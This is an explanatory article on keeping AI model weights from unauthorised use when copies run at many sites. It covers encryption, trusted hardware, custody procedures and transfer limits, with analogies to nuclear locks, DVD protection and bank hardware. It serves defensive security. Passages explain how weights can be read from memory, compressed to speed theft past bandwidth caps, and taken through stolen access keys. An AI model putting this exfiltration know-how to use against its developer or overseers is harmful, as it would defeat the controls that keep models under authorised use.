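# Preventing unauthorised use of AI models and weights held at many sites

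## How models come to run at many sites, and what counts as unauthorised use

Preventing unauthorised use of an AI model means stopping people from taking, running or querying it without permission from its developer, the organisation that made the model and decides where it may run. When developers ran their models only on their own machines or those of a few large cloud companies, this mainly meant guarding a small number of data centres. The number of sites grew during 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer leading models inside customers' own buildings, and several companies have agreed to bring theirs to classified military networks. Each site has a site operator, which runs the machines that hold the copy of the model. The operator has its own staff and sometimes its own view of what the model should be used for.

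### What a copy consists of

A trained model is a set of files that consist almost entirely of weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines them as the parameters that represent what the model knows. A much smaller file records the model's design, which is how the weights fit together into layers. Someone with the weights, the design and enough hardware can run the model as well as the developer can.

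Running a model is called inference. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The processor has to read weights from memory for each token, so they stay loaded while the service is running.

Even a very large model can be copied onto a single consumer disk within hours, however much it cost to train. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, a model of that size needs well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed to 4 bits per weight. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is not unusual in a data centre, can transfer that in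 about 19 minutes, and a 1-gigabit connection takes a little over three hours.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy can run on someone else's hardware without contacting anyone, so the developer may detect neither the theft nor the use. Undoing the theft is even harder than detecting it, because a thief who returns one copy may have made others, and no test can show that every copy is gone.

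The usual defence for valuable files is encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a secret number commonly 256 bits long, can unscramble it. A developer that ships a terabyte of encrypted weights to another site then only has to keep the 32-byte key secret. Methods for running a model on encrypted weights exist, but they add so much work that commercial services for large models don't use them. The site must therefore normally decrypt the weights into memory before the model can produce any output, and on an ordinary server the administrator can read that memory. In a design by the chip maker NVIDIA for placing closed models on customers' premises, the weights arrive encrypted and are decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory the administrator cannot read.

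### From the developer's own servers to published files

Much of the demand for running models at more sites comes from customers that must comply with data rules or protect confidential information. Turkish banks must keep systems and data inside the country, as an Akbank executive explained in Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), and many Brazilian law firms need client files to stay in their own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that a large US utility dropped its plan to test Anthropic's model Fable because Anthropic would not make an irrevocable promise to retain none of the utility's data. Cost is also a factor. One programmer at Dell ran up a cloud bill of $3,400 in a day, according to Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise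 datacentres*, though Dell tells this story to sell on-premise systems.

A developer that serves a model from **its own servers** keeps the files, the keys, the machines and a record of the conversations. This oversight helped Anthropic find and ban accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, CBS News reports. Users also lose some privacy, because a court can order the developer to hand over conversations it has stored. In January 2026 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified conversations to news organisations that were suing it.

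In a **partner cloud**, another company owns the machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes AWS as the data processor for that service. Anthropic then depends on AWS's guards, engineers and contracts as well as its own. Developers keep much more control with some partners than with others. Google plans to put its model Gemini into Google Cloud Dedicated, a cloud that local companies run for customers, mainly in Europe, who want to keep their data out of foreign governments' reach. The specifications reported in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) allow the local operator to run the system for 12 months without a connection to Google and to block Google's updates. Google has not given a launch date.

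On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that Claude would run in AWS AI Factories, installations that AWS builds in customers' own data centres. The customer provides the space and electricity. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* points out that the customer does not receive the model as a download. The customer's administrator chooses which accounts may use the installation, but only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure. AWS says its Nitro hardware prevents even these staff from logging in to the host machines or reading their memory. Infobae relays a report that the latest version of Nitro was one reason Anthropic allowed Claude to run outside the company's own environments.

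These are the companies' own assurances, and most of them concern the customer's data (questions, answers and uploaded files). There is less information about the weights, chiefly AWS's statement, relayed by ENTER.CO, that the installations meet security requirements set by Anthropic. It is also unclear how far the arrangement has progressed. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, writes that Akbank already uses it for customer support and risk management, but Infobae lists the bank among organisations that want to use it. OpenAI's models are also coming to the same installations, and Dell announced in May that Gemini would run on its servers at customers' sites.

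An **isolated government site** has no outside connection. Sambi (2026), a vice-president at Google, described the "air-gapped" form of Google Distributed Cloud as a fully disconnected system on hardware that Google supplies. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that defence and intelligence users can use Gemini inside it to search their own text, audio and video. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* records that the US Defense Department has authorised services on this platform at Impact Level 6, its grade for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists the companies that agreed with the department in May 2026 to bring AI to networks at that level and the one above. On a truly disconnected system, the developer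 cannot watch the queries or cut off an account remotely, and it learns only what the site chooses to tell it.

Under its early 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI supplies models only through the cloud and puts none on edge devices (computers out in the field), so that it can keep running and updating the filters that check how the military uses them. The terms appear in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*.

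The owner of a **personal device** has physical access to the hardware for as long as they want. In May 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced a laptop chip with up to 128 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for models of roughly 120 billion weights, which take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Many of the models people run this way are published, but a developer can also ship a closed model inside an application. The developer can then control its use only through the licence and any lock on the files.

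Anyone can download **published weights**, and the publisher cannot recall them. It can delete its page, but the copies that others have downloaded keep working, and nobody has a list of them. Inkling, a model of 975 billion weights that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, is free to download, and the aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs published models on its own isolated servers. Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge in a joint paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that safeguards on the provider's side "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. A published model's built-in refusals are also easy to remove. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the trade's word for models altered in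 this way. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the publisher has to find the people who break it and take them to court.

### Five kinds of unauthorised use

If the developer has not published a model's weights, using the model still requires permission. Unauthorised use can take forms that have little in common, and the biggest difference between them is who has the weights at the time.

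| Kind of use | Who holds the weights | What the offender starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | The thief, alongside the developer and the site operator, who still have theirs | No rights at all; needs the files, the key if they are encrypted, and hardware |
| Copying by an insider | The insider, or whoever receives the copy | A job that gives access to machines, files or keys |
| Use by a site beyond its permission | The site operator, lawfully | A working copy, hardware, and a valid permission with limits |
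| Use through stolen credentials | The developer or site operator, as before | Somebody else's password or access key |
| Use after permission has ended | The site operator, no longer lawfully | A working copy, hardware, and an expired or withdrawn permission |

Outsiders and insiders are harder to tell apart when several organisations share the work of running a model. Claude reached classified US military systems largely through Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. An engineer at such an intermediary is an outsider to the developer but may be an insider at the site. Outsiders also often get in by taking over an insider's account, so a theft can look like routine work until the files are gone.

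A site's operator can exceed its permission without stealing anything, because it already has everything it needs. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, for example, rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. A customer could also break its terms by running the model on more machines than it paid for or by letting a sister agency use it. The parties may also disagree about what the limits should be. As Vincent (2026) recounts in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", Anthropic insisted on exceptions, and the dispute ended in court.

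Stolen credentials let an attacker query the model but not copy its files. If someone notices the abuse, the developer or the site can end it by closing the account. Until then, the attacker can use the model for anything the account allows. This includes distillation, which copies the model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers.

The last row of the table depends on revocation, the withdrawal of a permission already given, which is slow at isolated sites. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February 2026 and began removing Claude from its classified systems. In September a senior official, Emil Michael, said the removal was about 90% complete. The department wanted the model gone, so this was not unauthorised use, but the removal was still incomplete after more than six months, and a reluctant customer could presumably take longer.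 Google's specifications allow a partner to operate for a year without contact and to refuse updates. Such a partner could ignore a withdrawal sent over the network for about a year, unless its copy had a built-in expiry date.

### Where a control can act, and what an attacker must defeat

Suppose an encrypted copy of a model sits on a server in a bank. The developer can try to prevent misuse at three points.

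Custody is the earliest of them. It means the people, places and records through which copies are held and accounted for, and it covers who brought the disk in, how many copies exist and who may enter the room. The rule that only AWS staff operate the machines in an AI Factory is part of custody. Access control decides which people or programs may reach the model or its files, and the bank's list of approved accounts is a simple case. Use authorisation is a permission without which a copy already in someone's hands will not run. In NVIDIA's design, the hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software is running on it and in what state. A separate service, called a key broker, releases the key only after checking that statement. Without the key, the bank's terabyte of model files is unreadable.

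Of the three, only use authorisation still offers any protection after a copy has left the site. A thief who has got past the guards and passwords has the files, but must still obtain the key or find a machine that the key broker will accept. Use authorisation does much less to stop a site that misuses a valid permission. The broker can verify the machine and the software, but not whether a ministry using them will ask the model for a translation or a list of dissidents. Only access control that examines the queries themselves could detect such misuse, and someone the ministry cannot overrule would have to run it.

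Each of these controls can rest on software alone or on hardware, which changes what an attacker has to defeat. A software lock restricts use through program code or changes to the weights, without special hardware. An attacker can get round it by editing the program, copying the decrypted weights out of memory, or working out how to reverse the changes to the weights. The machine's administrator already has the access to do all of this and needs only skill and patience. Only one person has to succeed, because an unlocked copy works for everyone who receives it.

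Hardware protection is a restriction enforced by a chip or a sealed device, and its makers intend it to hold even against the administrator. To defeat it, an attacker must extract a secret from the chip, forge its signature, or find a flaw in its design. That can take instruments and physical possession of the device, though some flaws can be exploited with software alone. A site operator already has possession, so the same chip is more exposed in a customer's building than in the developer's own. Many systems combine hardware and software protection. The key broker in NVIDIA's design is a program, and its decision to release a key is only as trustworthy as the chip's signature it relies on.

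## Earlier locks on distributed items: nuclear weapons, copy protection and payment hardware

Keeping control of an item that somebody else holds is a problem older than AI. The United States faced it with nuclear bombs at allied airfields, film studios with DVDs, and banks with the secret keys that protect card PINs. The results differ widely, partly because anyone with the right software can copy a film but not a bomb.

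### Nuclear weapons at allied bases

In the 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Western Europe, where it could not keep an army large enough to stop a Soviet invasion. Allied pilots were to fly some of the aircraft carrying them, although under US law only the president could authorise the weapons' use. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the bases with members of Congress. Burr (2014) retells what Agnew remembered years later about a stop in West Germany. Fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear weapons were virtually under the control of their German pilots, and a young American soldier was responsible for guarding the weapons. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

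President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies until plans for a lock were under way, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy also asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what a lock could achieve. Wiesner's answer, attached to the order published as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), listed four aims in rising order of difficulty. The first three things a lock might do were stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement of US control, and prevent American and allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or battle. The fourth was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the existing equipment could not fully achieve this last aim, because a seized weapon would have to destroy itself when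 someone tried to bypass the lock.

The cheapest of Wiesner's five options cost $2.9 million and covered only Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest option, which cost $23.4 million. His order, National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), applied to all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

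Many US officers opposed the locks because they resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted and feared that a lock would fail when they needed the weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that the generals came to accept the locks because they could station locked weapons closer to the front. If Soviet troops overran a position, they would capture bombs they could not use. The locks thus encouraged the army to put more weapons within an enemy's reach, much as AWS's Nitro hardware reportedly helped persuade Anthropic to let Claude run in customers' buildings.

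### How the locks work

This order led to a lock called the permissive action link. The *Nuclear Surety* chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. The designs are secret. Bellovin, a computer scientist, pieced together what he could from technical reports, congressional testimony and declassified papers, but warns that he knows nothing definite about the mechanism.

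Recent weapon codes have six or twelve digits. A thief entering one code per second would try all million six-digit combinations in under twelve days, so the lock also counts wrong entries. After too many, the weapon disables itself permanently and has to go back to the factory. The number of tries allowed is not public. If it were ten, random guessing against a six-digit code would succeed once in 100,000 thefts. An encrypted file cannot limit guesses this way, because a thief can copy it and test keys against the copies for as long as they like. File keys therefore have to be far longer than weapon codes.

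An attacker has a better chance by ignoring the code and wiring around the lock. This was possible but difficult with early links, some of which carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Agnew's proposal, from January 1961, placed the decoder deep inside the weapon, so that an attacker would have to take the bomb apart to reach it. Bellovin draws a general rule from the later designs that a lock should block the one path every use must take. A bomb cannot explode unless electrical energy reaches its detonators, and several of his sources hint that the link controls a switch in that circuit, behind a skin that detects tampering. He also concludes that the vital secret should not be inside the device, since an attacker who dismantled it would then find the code.

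The Defense Department's handbook describes two systems for disabling a nuclear weapon, neither of which is on every weapon. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and destroys them without waiting for a human decision. A command disablement system lets the people guarding a weapon ruin it on purpose, without an explosion. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) records that specialists at Sandia, which engineered much of this equipment, worked on simulating attackers from 1961 onwards.

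The locks supplemented an older safeguard, the two-person rule, which needs no machinery. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, studied how one disturbed person might set off a nuclear weapon and recommended that arming one take at least two people. Under the rule in force today, at least two vetted people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. AI developers have borrowed the idea for approving access to model weights.

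The rule depends on two colleagues continuing to check each other through long, dull shifts. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman missile launch officer, writes that crews regularly broke it by sleeping on duty and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. Launching a Minuteman also required the crew to turn two keys, several metres apart, within seconds of each other. Bellovin (2025) writes in *When your security is too secure* that launch officers worked out how one person could turn both, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string. He bases this on his reading, not on a test.

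### The conflict between "always" and "never"

The always/never rule in the US nuclear weapons programme is that a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The two demands conflict because a lock that stops a thief will also stop a crew with valid orders if the code does not reach them.

The Defense Department requires that, before a nuclear weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. The chapter that gives these limits contains no figure for theft or disobedience. Engineers can estimate how often lightning will strike a bomb, but they have no comparable statistics for a determined person who chooses how to attack it.

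Wiesner told Kennedy that the locks would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. The difficulty would be communication, since someone had to hold the code and get it to the unit in time. He added that commanders could, if circumstances demanded, give the code to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapon as ready as an unlocked one but also bring back the old risks.

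Blair says Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went further inside the United States. Crews had to enter an eight-digit code before a Minuteman missile would accept a launch command. Until 1977, by his account, the code was 00000000, every crew knew it, and their checklist included making sure the switches were still set to zeros. The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

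Blair quotes the Air Force's own records in reply. The technical manual in force in June 1973 gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist contains no step for entering anything else. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes new panels and the removal of the code from the launch centre, after which the crew had to receive it with the launch order. The passage Blair quotes does not mention zeros, but it confirms the more important point that the crews had the code before 1977. The command made the change because it wanted to save money on crews and let one officer nap during a shift, so it needed equipment to replace the second officer's oversight.

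In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) objects that Blair's story concerns the missile's launch controls, whereas a permissive action link sits inside the warhead and protects it after capture. The Pentagon had considered such links for Minuteman, but in August 1963 it postponed the decision until it had a feasibility study, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The all-zero code is therefore weak evidence about the locks inside warheads, though it is much better evidence of what an organisation may do with a lock it never wanted.

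Installation in Europe was slow as well. Bellovin found that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, and that half the links in use in 1981 were mechanical combination locks. Sandia's documentary, *Always/Never*, presents the two aims as balanced. Blair, whose interview was mostly cut from the film, told Burr that practice leaned "much more strongly toward always".

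### Copy protection and the single break

A studio that sells a film on disc cannot count on the buyer to help protect it. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, explained why technical protection kept failing too. It used "darknet" for all the networks and tools with which people share copies. Among millions of anonymous customers, a few will have the skill to remove any protection. People copy things they want when they can, and fast connections link them, so the skilled few only have to succeed once. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) summed this up as "break once, infringe anywhere" and concluded that copy protection has to be perfect.

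Biddle and colleagues distinguish protection that fails everywhere after one break from protection that an attacker has to defeat again on each device. Their example of the weaker kind is the scrambling system on DVDs. Each disc carried the key to its own film, encrypted separately with each key that the industry had issued to makers of players. A player used its built-in key to recover the disc's key and then unscrambled the film. Every player therefore held a key that could open any disc, and some players were just software on home computers. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from one of these and released DeCSS, a small tool that unlocked DVDs. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law made it a crime to develop such tools.

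By 2002, attackers had broken every software copy-protection system in use, including the DVD's, Biddle and colleagues wrote. Publishers could update their systems after a break, but an update protected only what they sold afterwards. Some hoped to deter copying by putting a hidden mark in each customer's copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its buyer. But customers who obtained several copies could average them and badly damage the mark.

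The paper also describes recordings, which are data like model weights, as harder to protect than programs. To tie a program to one computer, a publisher has to stop people from altering the part that checks the computer's identity. Protecting a recording also requires keeping a key hidden.

Two features of closed AI models make the comparison less bleak. The first is that fewer parties hold copies. Biddle and colleagues excluded military and industrial secrets from their argument because the owners of such secrets do not give them to millions of strangers, and an AI developer may have copies at only ten or a hundred sites. Even so, a small risk at each site grows quickly with the number of sites. If each site had, for illustration, a 1% chance per year of losing its copy, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss in a year across n sites would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about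 10% for ten sites and 63% for a hundred. The second feature is that a thief may keep the stolen copy private. Someone who unlocks a film gains little by hiding it, whereas an intelligence service with a rival's model has good reason not to publish it, which limits who else can use the copy but does not stop the service from using it.

### Payment hardware security modules

Since the 1970s, banks have protected PINs with sealed computers called hardware security modules. When a customer types a PIN at another bank's cash machine, the keypad encrypts it immediately. The encrypted PIN travels through several companies' computers, and at each handover a module decrypts it internally and encrypts it again with the next company's key. A module at the customer's own bank checks the PIN and returns a yes or a no. The administrators of these computers should never see a PIN or a key, because both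 exist in readable form only inside the modules and the keypad.

A good module has sensors for drilling, extreme temperatures and odd voltages, and erases its keys if any of them trigger. The bank can recover because several officers hold separate parts of the master key, and together they can load it into a spare module. A false alarm therefore causes only some inconvenience, so the module can erase its keys at the slightest sign of tampering. This removes much of the conflict that troubled the generals.

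Researchers have nevertheless extracted secrets from these devices, and two well-known attacks did so without tampering with the casing. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University combined ordinary commands to an IBM module in a way its designers had not foreseen. They then found a weak key by trying possible values on cheap hardware, and used it to extract other keys. Two years later Bond and Piotr Zieliński described how a dishonest bank programmer could alter one input to the command that checks PINs and use the module's yes or no answers to work out a four-digit PIN. This took an average of 15 tries, compared with 5,000 by guessing. Any command a module accepts could allow such an attack, so designers keep the list short.

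Banks publish little about breaches, so the record is less complete than it is for DVDs. But banks worldwide still rely on these modules after half a century, and have been able to fix known flaws by changing software and replacing keys. They also have an advantage that film studios lacked, because the bank holding the module loses money if it fails and so wants the lock to work.

### How far the comparison holds for AI models

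Parts of the nuclear weapon designers' solution to locking carry over to AI models. A stolen server that contains encrypted weights but no key is much like a captured bomb without its code. The model cannot be used without decrypting the weights, so a developer can prevent its use by withholding the key. Critics of nuclear comparisons for AI usually have treaties and inspections in mind, not this narrower engineering problem. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a non-proliferation framework inflates expectations and distracts from rules for particular sectors. A roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) found the nuclear analogy "informative and incomplete".

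The similarity to nuclear weapons ends once the model starts running. A crew unlocks a bomb shortly before using it, and the explosion destroys it. A model may run for months with its weights decrypted in memory, and an attacker at the site can wait for the developer to unlock it.

A bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. Suppose a developer has encrypted copies of one model at twenty sites and an attacker extracts the decrypted weights from one of them. The attacker no longer needs to open the locks at the other nineteen, however good they are. Disabling those nineteen copies would cut off the developer's customers without affecting the thief. Somebody who defeats the lock on a warhead gets only that warhead, and has to steal another before using the method again. A warhead that has wrecked itself also stays unusable until a weapons plant rebuilds it, whereas a server that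 erases its key protects the model only if nobody has already copied the weights.

The pressure to keep the system always usable is likely to return as well. A hospital or ministry that depends on a model will worry that a failed connection could cut it off from an outside key and stop its work. Its administrators then have a motive to keep the key beside the encrypted files, where a thief would find both. People also dispute whether a developer should be able to refuse the key at all.

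Payment modules are the more encouraging precedent, though a PIN key is far easier to protect than a model. A module can store the 32-byte key to the weights very securely, but its protection ends when it releases that key to an ordinary server. To get the full benefit, a designer would have to put the weights and the processors that use them inside the sealed boundary, as proposals for secure weight modules do. The boundary would then enclose a terabyte or more of memory, and the module could no longer accept only a short list of commands, since users can ask a model almost anything and receive pages of text in reply. A developer also cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank can replace a lost key and refuse transactions that use the old one.

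## Keeping custody of the copies

A developer cannot cancel stolen weights, so it has to keep control of the copies. Much of this is ordinary procedure, such as signing for disks, counting copies and checking on colleagues. In the two best-known leaks of model weights, nobody had to break any encryption.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it had approved individually. About a week later somebody posted the files on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was a compressed version of an older model and contained a hidden mark, but the mark could not undo the downloads. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counts at least one of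 these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of a model among the best of its time.

Both leaks were failures of custody. The recipients had permission to hold the files and could copy them like any others, so each developer was trusting everyone with access not to pass them on.

The public record of later thefts is bound to be incomplete, because a developer may not notice a theft and has commercial reasons to keep quiet if it does. One incident that became public in 2026 involved misuse of models but no theft of weights. In April an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The contractors used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*,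 the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it on the day it found out. Anthropic's June policy proposal (2026) defines unauthorised removal of weights as a "critical safety incident".

### Sending a copy to a new site

Suppose a developer has agreed to install its model at a bank. The finished weights are in the storage attached to the training machines, where researchers work on the model every day. Most of them need to run or adjust the model, but very few need to read the whole weights file. The control at this step is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. With it, fewer people could leak the weights, and an outsider would have fewer accounts to hijack to reach them.

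RAND recommends that a company worried about organised criminals and its own staff let researchers use the weights only through programs that run the model without handing over the file. Such programs are hard to design. For example, if a function returns one weight at a time, somebody could call it for every weight in turn. RAND also suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under a cap on output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

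In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* still lists storing weights on servers rather than local devices as a separate control.

Under RAND's 2024 recommendations, several people must **approve** each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and they approve a fixed number of copies. This adapts the two-person rule for nuclear weapons and guards against one employee who is dishonest, careless or under somebody else's control. It fails if the second person approves everything without looking, or if an attacker has taken over both accounts. Such an attacker could, in a single night, propose and approve a change to the software that guards the weights. RAND's stricter recommendations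 therefore delay such changes by at least 24 hours to give other staff a chance to object.

The developer then encrypts the file and sends it over a network or by courier on a disk. Encryption protects the file if it is intercepted or the disk is lost, provided the key is sent separately. Who holds the key and when they release it are separate questions.

**On receipt**, the bank must check that the file is the one the developer sent. Both sides calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one bit does, and the developer digitally signs its hash so that nobody can substitute another. Comparing the hashes exposes tampering on the way, such as altered weights that make the model misbehave. The bank also signs a receipt with the disk's serial number, the time and the name of the person now responsible, so that there is no period for which each side could later claim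 that the other had the disk. Neither the hash nor the receipt shows whether somebody copied the file in transit, so the encryption is still needed.

From then on the bank's employees are part of the developer's security, although the developer didn't hire them. RAND recommends background checks for all staff and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people around them had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Vetting can therefore help, but only if colleagues report what they see. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists what the field should do next, based on input from more than 20 specialists and officials. The list includes staff vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, and ranks the sharing of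 incident reports between companies second in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

### Inventory, backups and updates

An inventory records every copy, its version, the machine it is on and the person responsible for it. It helps developers keep track of copies that might otherwise be forgotten, such as one that an engineer made for a test and left on a poorly protected server. An attacker could steal the weights from that copy even if every other copy were very well protected. RAND recommends that developers either make unrecorded copies technically impossible or regularly search their networks for them. It also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to visit, with an alarm that goes off when anyone opens it, but many of its experts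 doubt that such traps work.

The developer cannot run these searches at the bank unless the contract allows it. Without that permission, its inventory lists only what the bank reports. Signed logs make false reports harder, especially if the machines write them to a system where entries can be added but not edited. For its fourth security level, RAND recommends sending the logs over a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, so that an intruder who controls the server cannot erase logs already sent.

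Backups can accidentally create copies that are missing from the inventory. If decrypted weights are on a disk that is backed up every night, each backup makes another readable copy. The bank should back up only the encrypted file, or nothing at all if the developer can send a replacement quickly. Emergency access is also a risk. RAND's interviewees said that a few people in operations or legal departments often have special access to everything, including encryption keys, for use in a crisis. An attacker who takes over one of those accounts gets past most other defences. At RAND's highest security level, nobody can recover a lost key. This removes the danger, but a site that loses its key could be without its model until the developer supplies another copy.

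Each new version of the model must go through approval, transfer and receipt again, and someone must remove the old copy. Other updates are security patches, which close flaws that attackers may already know about. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than two years. Under RAND's third security level, production systems must install a critical patch within seven days or lose access until they do. A partner running Google's local cloud may refuse updates, so it could break the seven-day rule for months.

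A site should also check the developer's signature on every update, since a forged update could contain code that sends the weights to a thief. This check won't catch malicious code added by attackers who have got into the system where the developer builds its software. This happened in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, when customers installed a malicious update that carried a genuine signature.

### Why nobody can prove a copy is gone

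When the contract ends, the developer wants the bank to return or destroy its copy. But the bank may have copied the disk before returning it, and the developer can't tell from the disk whether it did.

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index and leaves the contents until something else overwrites them. Even overwriting may not erase everything on a solid-state drive, which spreads data across spare cells that the operating system cannot address. Parts of the weights may also survive in backups, temporary files and faulty disks returned to the manufacturer, and an honest bank could miss some of these.

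Proving deletion to a suspicious developer is harder still. The bank can produce a signed log showing that a deletion command ran, or invite the developer to watch a machine shred the disks, but both are evidence only about particular disks. A stronger test is to fill a drive of known capacity with random data and then ask for all of it back. If the drive returns everything correctly, it had no room left for the weights. But the test covers only the drives that the bank presents, and a terabyte fits on a cheap spare drive.

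The practical alternative is to destroy the key. If the bank held only encrypted files, every copy becomes useless at once, including forgotten ones. The developer still has to be sure that nobody at the bank extracted the key or the decrypted weights, which depends on how the model ran there. Without that assurance, the developer can rely only on a certificate of destruction and the right to sue.

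### How fast the weights can leave

Large models take longer to move than most secrets. Sending a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) over a link that carries 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. A developer can therefore gain time by limiting the speed of the outbound connection, and for a text service this need not hurt customers. A model writing 100 tokens per second produces roughly 400 bytes of English text per second, so a 10-megabit link could carry about 3,000 such answers at once.

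Compression greatly weakens this defence. If the terabyte holds 500 billion weights at 16 bits each, a thief with access to the machine can round them to 4 bits before sending them, which cuts the transfer to a quarter of a terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently at that precision. The file that leaked from Mistral's customer was compressed in a similar way. Many large models also consist of separate parts, only some of which are used for any one token, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous if stolen.

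| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16 bits each | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| All the weights at 4 bits each | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits each | 62.5 gigabytes | 14 hours |

RAND advises developers to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its file size. The nine days would then become at most 22 hours.

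A slow link also helps only if somebody notices the transfer. A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out the bank's customers and attract attention, but one who used a tenth of it might go unnoticed and would have the 4-bit copy in 23 days. For this reason RAND's fourth level limits the total data that may leave, and enforces the limit with hardware such as low-capacity cables. Its example is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, enough for an average of about four answers at a time at the speed assumed above. That would be enough for a small research group but not for a busy commercial service. These figures help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. RAND says that the right threshold needs more research.

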